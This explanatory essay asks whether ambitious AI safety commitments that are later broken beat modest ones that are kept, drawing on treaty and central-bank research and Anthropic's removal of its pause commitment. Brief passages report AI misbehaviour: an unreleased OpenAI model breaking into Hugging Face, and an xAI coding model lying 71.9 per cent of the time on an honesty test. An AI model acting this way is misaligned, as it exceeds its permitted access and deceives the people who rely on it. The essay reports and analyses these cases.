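# Is an ambitious AI safety commitment that is later broken better than a modest one that is kept?

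## What is being compared, and what counts as breaking a commitment?

An AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise about what it will do to limit the harm its systems could cause. Since 2023, most large developers have made such promises, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These ranged from modest ones, such as testing a model before release, to ambitious ones, such as stopping work on more powerful models if the company could not make them safe. Companies have since dropped, softened or missed several of the ambitious promises, and people who pressed for them now have to ask whether smaller promises that were kept would have done more good.

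### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of these promises appear in a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual parts. The company identifies how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. It explains how it will test for dangerous abilities, lists the safeguards it would need at each level of ability, and sets up procedures to ensure its staff follow the policy. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities up to "Critical", and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

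The main component of such a document is the *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or release if it is not. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to advise someone who has a college education but no specialist training, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, well enough to give that person a better than 10 per cent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has this ability, the company may offer it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The company must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to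 obtain them. A company that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, it would probably have to stop further development earlier, at the first warning signs. A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are missing.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra and that it was pausing some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" grade in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, which requires stronger safeguards under the Preparedness Framework.

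Besides their own frameworks, AI companies have made two sets of joint pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, listed in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, made the eight pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which range from testing models for dangerous uses to marking AI-generated images. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

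### What makes a commitment ambitious

Ambition here means the difference between what a company promises and what it would do without the promise. That difference is small for two of the White House pledges. In the eighth, companies whose business was building advanced AI agreed to build advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. In the third, they agreed to protect their unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which a firm has commercial reasons to do anyway. The third pledge still has some value, because a careless company might otherwise have guarded its weights badly, but it is much closer to ordinary business than a promise to give up a finished product.

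How demanding a commitment is depends on who makes it and when, as well as on its wording. A well-staffed laboratory may easily meet a testing requirement that a small one could hardly meet. A promise to pause at a dangerous capability requires almost nothing in a year when no model comes near it. Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment primer, counted this in favour of such conditional promises. People who expected dangerous models soon would see real safeguards coming, while sceptics would expect little beyond some testing, so both could agree to the same text. But it also means that a company can sign a demanding promise while it still looks easy to keep, and discover later how much it requires.

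A long document is not necessarily ambitious either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks then in existence against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The criteria were for good risk management and do not measure ambition directly, but one reason the paper gives for the low scores is relevant to ambition. Most companies attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to weighty steps like pausing development. A company bound only by such phrases can still do what it would have done anyway, however long its document is. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, raised the concern that a company could publish a basically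 meaningless policy without people noticing, because so few people paid attention to what existing policies contained.

### Five things that people call breaking

The clearest way to break a commitment is to violate its terms while it is still in force. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control over its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Although the accusation is not a regulator's finding, it has legal weight because SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

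Companies can also miss deadlines, some by longer than others. Ten months after the Paris summit, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still listed six signatories of the Seoul text without a safety framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had published a summary of its existing practices instead. Gallagher's 2026 article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months late.

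Rewriting a promise before it binds is harder to judge. The best-known case is Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment from the RSP in February 2026. Revision is not wrong in itself. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, Alaga and colleagues count regular review in a framework's favour, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained why in public. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without clear justification, and they point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a retreat from an improvement when a company publishes no log of its changes. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework raises the same difficulty. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation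 that a document dating mostly from 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be true, but a company would also say this if it had begun to find the old rules too restrictive.

Some commitments include an *escape clause*, which lets a company set the commitment aside in stated circumstances. Karnofsky's sample clause in the Carnegie Endowment primer would release a company when a rival not covered by the commitments is close to building more capable models. OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its standards if a rival ships first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post. A company that invoked such a clause would be following its framework as written, but anyone who remembered only the headline promise would probably call it a breach.

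Finally, a company can reinterpret a commitment without changing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had graded "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that, on the ordinary reading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that grade called for safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the passage. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

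The categories overlap. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, saying the threshold did not apply to coding models. Gallagher classifies this as ignoring the rules, but on xAI's reading the company did not break its commitment.

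If a company misses a deadline or fails to meet a term, the text of its commitment still stands, and a journalist, an employee or a court can hold the company to it. Rewriting the commitment removes the text they would rely on. "Broken" therefore has to cover both failing to meet the terms and withdrawing them before they could bind the company, and any verdict on a particular company depends on which one happened.

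### Four outcomes, of which two are in dispute

Combining the size of the promise with what became of it gives four outcomes.

| | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambitious** | The company does much more than it would have done | The company does less than it promised, though possibly more than it would have done |
| **Modest** | The company does slightly more than it would have done | The company fails at something easy |

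Few people would argue about the top left or the bottom right. If the promised measures reduce risk and their drawbacks are tolerable, an ambitious promise that the company keeps is the best of the four, and a modest one that it breaks has few advantages. People disagree about the other two.

The case for an ambitious promise that is later broken is that it can do good before the break. A demanding public target can act as a *forcing function*, making an organisation prioritise work it would otherwise put off. A company that gets halfway to an ambitious goal may have done more than one that fully meets a modest goal. The promise can also affect other companies. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, observes that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that spreads through voluntary pledges can become a standard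 that binds firms that never volunteered. An ambitious promise also exposes a company to a risk it would not face if it had never promised much. Wildeford notes that a company that backslides in public risks outrage and government action.

Defenders of modest promises reply that an ambitious one wins public trust before the company has kept it, and the company may never keep it. Meanwhile, the company can enjoy a reputation for safety that its conduct has not earned, which critics call *safety-washing*, and legislators may hold back because the problem seems to be under control. A threshold that would halt a lucrative product also puts pressure on staff to conclude that the model has not crossed it. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic. Once the company has broken one promise, people have less reason to trust its next one, perhaps when they most need to rely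 on it. Keeping a modest promise produces a tested practice, the kind that lawmakers can most easily turn into rules.

Both sides can find support in the rubric that Alaga and colleagues devised for grading frameworks from A to F. Its seven criteria fall into three groups. Effectiveness concerns whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, adherence whether the company will follow it, and assurance whether outsiders can check. An ambitious framework will tend to do well on effectiveness and badly on adherence, where one criterion is whether the measures are realistic or "overly ambitious". A modest framework will tend to do the reverse. The rubric gives the criteria no weights, and its designers advise against a single overall grade, so it doesn't settle which kind of framework is better. A footnote suggests a possible formula that multiplies the three group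 scores, each with its own weight, but these weights scale every framework's total by the same factor and so cannot change the ranking. With equal assurance, a framework that scores 0.9 on effectiveness and 0.3 on adherence ties with one that scores 0.3 and 0.9.

### The comparison that nobody gets to observe

The question calls for comparing what a company does under an ambitious promise with what it would do under a modest one, along with each promise's effects on rivals, the law and the company's credibility. Checking conduct against the promise is the natural way to judge a company, but it doesn't answer this question. Suppose a company would employ 40 people on security if it made no promise. It promises 200, hires until it has 90, and then abandons the target. Had it promised 50, it would have employed 50. The modest promise does better on compliance, at 100 per cent against 45, but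 the broken one puts more people on security, 90 against 50. If the company instead drops back to 40 after abandoning its target, the modest promise does better on both measures. The original 40 is the baseline for judging how ambitious each promise was, but it isn't part of the final comparison.

A developer makes only one of the two commitments, so we can't observe what it would have done under the other. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and put its largest training run on hold. It also required its most capable training runs to use a monitoring system that adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need, as Constantin reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the evidence about Astra, and an incident in which one of its unreleased models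 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer with a much weaker framework, or none, might also have slowed down after that, so the slowdown may not show that a demanding framework worked.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can compare companies that promised different amounts, but a company that promises more may have cared more about safety to begin with. They can compare one company before and after it changed its promise, but its models, its rivals and the law will have changed in the meantime. Insiders can testify about what a pledge made them do, but they usually have a stake in the answer. Treaties and corporate climate targets supply many more cases and longer records, but those settings differ from AI development in ways that are hard to correct for.

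## In theory, how much should a company promise?

Political scientists and economists have long studied similar promises outside AI. States sign treaties that no world government enforces, and governments announce limits on inflation or borrowing that they can later ignore. Research on both gives reasons to promise a lot and reasons to promise less, and it helps identify what one would need to know about an AI company to choose between them.

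### What a good record of compliance shows

In the early 1990s many scholars of international law were optimistic about treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states seldom break them on purpose. They attributed most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large social and economic changes take. For example, four years after the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported how much of these chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody could measure how often states comply in general, and offered the tendency to comply as a working assumption.

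The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts equally few mistakes at concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra with little time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by playing easier music, so she learns little from the count unless she also considers how hard the pieces were. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely negotiate one they expect to keep violating.

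Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's *depth*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. An AI company's commitment is ambitious in the same sense if it requires the company to depart far from what it would have done anyway. Some famous treaties were shallow. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, which was close to what both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it more than any other arms agreement. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. A footnote in Chayes and Chayes gives perhaps the best example of the opposite problem. Members of the International Whaling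 Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

An AI company has even more freedom than a state to choose commitments that are easy to keep, since it usually writes its safety framework alone. Perfect compliance with that framework is therefore weak evidence that the framework did any good. This removes one argument for modest promises, but it doesn't show that ambitious ones are better.

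Deeper promises also need a stronger threat of punishment behind them. Downs and colleagues model two states that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each would gain more for a while by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. Each state is deterred mainly by the prospect that the other will raise its tariffs again. In their numerical example, the threat of two periods of high tariffs can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanently high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. By the same reasoning, an AI company that faces only weak penalties will keep modest promises and break sufficiently demanding ones. The model does not cover how much good a promise might do before the company breaks it.

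Downs and colleagues concede that the link between depth and punishment has exceptions. The START treaty, for example, cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. They add that the Soviet system was disappearing at the time, so it is hard to say what either side would have done without the treaty.

### What can follow an easy promise, or a broken one

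Chayes and Chayes also defend modest promises on the grounds that they can grow. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 per cent cut in the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved, by 2000. By June 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out by the same date. Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol itself achieved much at first, since most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. Even so, comparing one modest promise with one ambitious promise would miss that the modest one here was a step towards the ambitious one. This defence depends on someone raising the requirement later.

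By contrast, many states signed demanding human rights agreements, some with no serious intention of complying, but Chayes and Chayes credit the texts with helping to bring about the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe. The Helsinki declaration of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights provisions, was not even legally binding. A Carnegie Council commentary on the Paris climate agreement ranks the Helsinki declaration among the most successful human rights instruments, because regular review conferences gave campaigners inside those countries something to organise around. Helsinki is probably the most encouraging precedent for an ambitious promise that its maker doesn't keep. It worked through an *accountability hook*, a published promise that outsiders can hold the signatory to, and it needed both the text and the review conferences to continue despite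 the violations.

The causes of a breach matter too. If a company misses a security target because it cannot hire enough specialists, it may still have made every reasonable effort, which would give people little reason to distrust its next promise. Yet neither ambiguity nor incapacity excuses AI companies as readily as it excuses states. A company that drafts its own framework is responsible for the vague phrases in it. And Chayes and Chayes point out that some promises need no capacity, since any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A pause commitment is largely of this kind, because a company can hardly claim that it didn't know how to stop a training run, even if stopping is very expensive.

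### Credibility and flexibility

A company might be unwise to bind itself completely, even if it could. Economists have studied this problem mainly in central banking, where *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) describes a tension between credibility and flexibility.

Suppose a central bank promises low inflation. If unions and employers believe the promise when they agree wages, the bank can create some jobs by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Unions and employers foresee this, so they agree wages that allow for higher inflation, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. The bank would do better if it could make itself unable to break the promise. An AI company that makes a pause commitment has a similar problem. It wants employees, legislators and rivals to rely on the promise today. When the promise falls due, the company will have a valuable model nearly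 ready, and it will already have had much of the benefit of their trust.

Yet a central bank that held inflation at 2 per cent through a war or a banking panic would do serious damage. If it reserves the right to depart from the target when circumstances justify it, politicians may treat an approaching election as sufficient reason. A commitment to pause AI development can likewise be too rigid or too loose. If a company stopped work while a reckless rival carried on, the world might be no safer. But a company that may resume whenever it judges a rival to be reckless has promised very little. Escape clauses are meant to settle in advance which circumstances justify departing from a commitment.

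Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, express the tension as a formula for the expected loss to society. One part of the loss comes from the temptation to inflate, and it shrinks as the bank becomes stricter about inflation and freer of the government. The other part comes from failing to cushion the economy against shocks, and it grows with the same changes. The best degree of strictness is the one at which a little more would add as much to the second part as it took from the first. That degree is lower when shocks are more variable and higher when the temptation to inflate is stronger. AI developers face frequent shocks, because their technology and their rivals change quickly, and strong temptation, because a finished model is worth a great deal. So they can't use the formula to decide whether to promise more or less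 without some estimate of which problem is larger.

Lohmann's earlier work, which she summarises in the 2003 article, suggests a way to get some of each. A government appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, and overruling the banker would damage the government politically. In ordinary times that damage would outweigh any gain, so the government leaves the banker alone. After an extreme shock, the banker gives the government just enough of what it wants that overruling isn't worthwhile, so the commitment loosens without the government having to break it.

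How much a broken promise damages the reputation of whoever made it depends on who is watching. Voters can throw a government out, but few will follow its explanation of why it had to abandon a target. Specialists can judge the explanation but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to the specialists who followed it, and according to Lohmann its reputation did not suffer. An institution can therefore miss a demanding target with little damage, at least if it keeps setting targets and has an expert audience that accepts its reasons. The Bundesbank also had a good record on inflation, which was what the German public cared about. An AI company that abandons a safety target has no equally visible result to point to, because the absence of a catastrophe so far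 is poor evidence that its precautions are adequate.

Timing also affects credibility. In the model in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets* (Clayton and Schaab, 2022), a government can safely let a central bank change its own target, as long as the bank does so one period in advance. With that notice, the bank can't use the change to act on a temptation it faces now. Applied loosely to AI, this suggests judging a revised safety framework partly by when the company revised it. Weakening a threshold a year before any model comes near it is different from weakening it when a model is about to cross it, even though the company withdraws the promise before it binds in both cases.

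### When a strict limit is worth setting even if someone will break it

Formal research on government borrowing comes closest to addressing the choice between a strict promise that someone may break and a lax one that everyone keeps. Governments keep to their own legal limits on deficits, debt and spending only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022). The paper uses a model to examine whether this is a sign of bad rules.

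In the model, a government undervalues the future and likes to spend now. It also knows more than outsiders can about how urgently the country needs the money. Society sets a deficit limit and can punish the government for exceeding it, but the punishment has a maximum size and hurts society too. If punishments are weak, a limit loose enough for the government to respect even in the worst emergency would restrain it very little in normal years. A tighter limit would restrain the government most of the time, but when a severe shock arrived, the government would breach it and a harmful punishment would follow.

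Halac and Yared prove that, under an assumption about how shocks are distributed, a tighter limit that the government sometimes breaches is better only if the available punishments are weak and severe shocks are relatively unlikely. If severe shocks are common, breaches harm society too often, and it should relax the limit. If punishments are strong, society can set a strict limit that the government always respects. Breaches can therefore happen under the best available rule, so a breach doesn't by itself prove that the rule was a mistake.

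For AI companies, the condition about punishment often holds, since many of their promises are voluntary. The condition about shocks is more doubtful. If a demanding commitment becomes very hard to keep whenever a rival releases a stronger model, severe shocks are almost routine, and a less demanding commitment is better under the model. The model also fits imperfectly because society sets the limit in it, whereas an AI company usually sets its own, and because it leaves out the possibility that a government abandons the rule altogether. Halac and Yared mention that something like this happened in Chile, where the government breached its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration went on ignoring it.

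### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what happens after the breach. One unit is a fixed amount of safety effort beyond what a company would have made with no pledge. Under a modest pledge, the company adds 1 unit in each of five periods. Under an ambitious pledge, it adds 3 units in each of the first two periods and then drops the pledge.

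| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest pledge, kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ambitious pledge, dropped; nothing persists | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Ambitious pledge, dropped; half the gain persists | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

If the company returns to its old habits after the breach, the ambitious pledge leads by only 1 unit. That lead disappears if lost credibility makes the company's later promises achieve 1 unit less. If half of the gain persists, perhaps because the company keeps the security team it hired, the lead is 5.5 units, and later promises would have to achieve 5.5 units less to cancel it. In general, if a share *s* of the gain persists, the three later periods add 9*s* units and the break-even loss is 1 + 9*s*.

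The size of the credibility loss is an empirical question that experiments on broken promises can help answer, but it should depend partly on what people expected. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that goes back on its plans with a fixed probability that everyone knows. If people had similarly allowed from the start for the chance that an AI company would break its pledge, they would learn little when it did. They would also have relied on the pledge less while it stood, so the company would have gained less from making it.

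The result also depends on the choice of five periods. Under the modest pledge, the company keeps adding 1 unit per period for as long as it keeps its word. If less than a third of the ambitious gain persists, the modest pledge eventually catches up. It draws level in period 6 if nothing persists and in period 12 if a fifth does. If more than a third persists, it never catches up. The ambitious pledge also does worse if the company breaks it earlier. Had the company dropped it after one period with nothing persisting, its total would have been 3 units, against 5 for the modest pledge.

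The totals so far count every unit of effort as equally useful, but a company under pressure to meet a striking target may spend some of its effort on things that are easy to announce and do little to reduce risk. If all the effort under the modest pledge is useful and none persists after the ambitious pledge is abandoned, the ambitious pledge produces less useful effort once more than a sixth of its total is wasted. If half persists, slightly more than half of the total can be wasted and the ambitious pledge still produces more useful effort. Useful effort may also come at the wrong time. The ambitious pledge delivers most of its effort early, but the danger may be greatest in period 5, when the company makes an effort of 1 under the modest pledge and either 0 or 1.5 under the abandoned one. This is especially worrying for if-then commitments, which fall due when a company's models become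 dangerous.

The figure of 3 units is an assumption, and only evidence on difficult targets can test it. The example also ignores how rivals and legislators might respond. A rival might copy the ambitious pledge and keep it, adding units that the table leaves out, or it might take the breach as permission to drop its own pledge, which would subtract some. Legislators might turn the pledge into a legal requirement before the company abandoned it, which would preserve most of the gain, or they might legislate later in response to the breach.

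The table also leaves out safety work that the company never promised to do. If meeting the ambitious target takes 1 unit per period away from that work, perhaps by moving researchers to work that counts toward the pledge, the net gain is 2 units per period. If none of that gain persists after the pledge is broken, the ambitious pledge yields 4 units in total, less than the modest one, even without counting any loss of trust in the company.

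## What did Anthropic promise about pausing, and did it break the promise?

Anthropic's pause commitment is the closest real counterpart to the ambitious pledge in that example. The company made it in September 2023, left it in place through three revisions of the RSP, and removed it in February 2026, before the commitment had required a pause.

### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) built its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to make the model's weights hard to steal for any attacker without a state's resources. Before releasing it,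 the company would have to have experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic promised, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. Staff would test for the next safety level every three months, and each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger before a model reached that level, to leave a safety margin. If a model triggered them and the next level's protections weren't ready, the company would stop training and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay halted until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights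 and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

Anthropic left itself two ways out of the commitment. It could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the board. It expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a level. It could also loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition would not come close to qualifying. In a footnote, Anthropic added that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own.

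Anthropic also drew attention to the promise. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described its protocols as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect. In 2026 Anthropic gave up the commitment on the grounds that it couldn't make such promises unilaterally.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

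In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise but loosened many of the surrounding rules. It doubled the interval between full assessments to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin. Early signs of self-replication would now lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, rather than automatically triggering ASL-3. Some changes made the policy stricter. For example, Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold, instead of running a fixed list of tests.

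The October revision also widened the escape clause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. That developer could be a commercial rival, whereas the first version had referred to emergencies and rogue states.

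Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its public log of changes that it had also missed some requirements during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of its evaluations, and in one area did not design the tests to establish the safety margin. These were slight violations of the policy's terms, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it believed the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, those safeguards included security against theft by states. Eleven months later, Anthropic said that the strongest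 safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Version 2.1 also dropped the 2023 promise to define tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic explained that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly increase them. That may be right, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it first had to meet it, and Clayton and Schaab's model of inflation targets gives reason to distrust changes made at such a time.

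### What version 3.0 removed

The rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. The main changes were these.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | No general duty to pause; Anthropic promises to delay in two situations |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Anthropic had to maintain them | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them, whatever rivals do |
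| Security against theft of weights by states | Anthropic needed it for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic would have to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims | No separate threshold |

The ASL-3 protections include automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, rewards for people who find ways round those filters, and security controls. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. It did weaken its promises about future safeguards, replacing them with regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals that it described as non-binding.

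Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow situations, both involving models capable enough to double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match them. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which Anthropic says is likely enough to prepare for.

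Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. As a result, uncertainty about competitors is now a reason against delaying, whereas before it was a reason to delay.

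Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Anthropic would not breach this statement of intention by considering a pause and deciding against one.

### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models. He said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

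In the policy, Anthropic presents pausing as a collective-action problem that no company can solve alone, because the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

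Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties in the announcement that accompanied the policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, politicians in Washington had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth.

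Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged SL5, RAND's top security level, "currently not possible". The report only partly supports this argument, because the old policy's firm minimum was one level lower. Williams and Freund equate that minimum with RAND's SL4, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made the broader claim that he saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states within about two years without pausing or slowing down to a similar degree. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need such protection by then.

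Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The commitment would have been modest while still appearing ambitious, and outsiders might have taken years to notice.

The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic would not want to pause alone. It explains less well why the company had to drop the promise, because the 2024 escape clause already let it continue if a rival was reckless. Mowshowitz points out that the rewrite also lets Anthropic be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, even if the extra risk it creates is large. Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025, and he says that neither a sudden rise in danger nor a new loss of hope in regulation prompted it. He thinks the old design was flawed and that a promise to pause regardless of what others did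 had never been a good idea.

### The dispute over whether this was a breach

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it published the original RSP, saw that document as a first version that would change a great deal. He says such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause with no law behind it was never a core goal, and notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. But he accepts that the document was easy to read as a promise to pause alone if necessary, holds Anthropic responsible for that, and wishes the original had not given that impression so strongly.

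Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that when he asked Anthropic's staff about this, they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some also told him that Anthropic was aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it fell short. Habryka thinks a company has not committed itself to pausing under a condition if it can rewrite that condition whenever it likes.

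In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence in bold type, and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said that he had defended only the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change them. He added that the case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now thought extremely unlikely, and that people should therefore expect less of them. His defence is literally correct, since the complaint was about clarity. But anyone who received his answer in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic meant to pause under those conditions.

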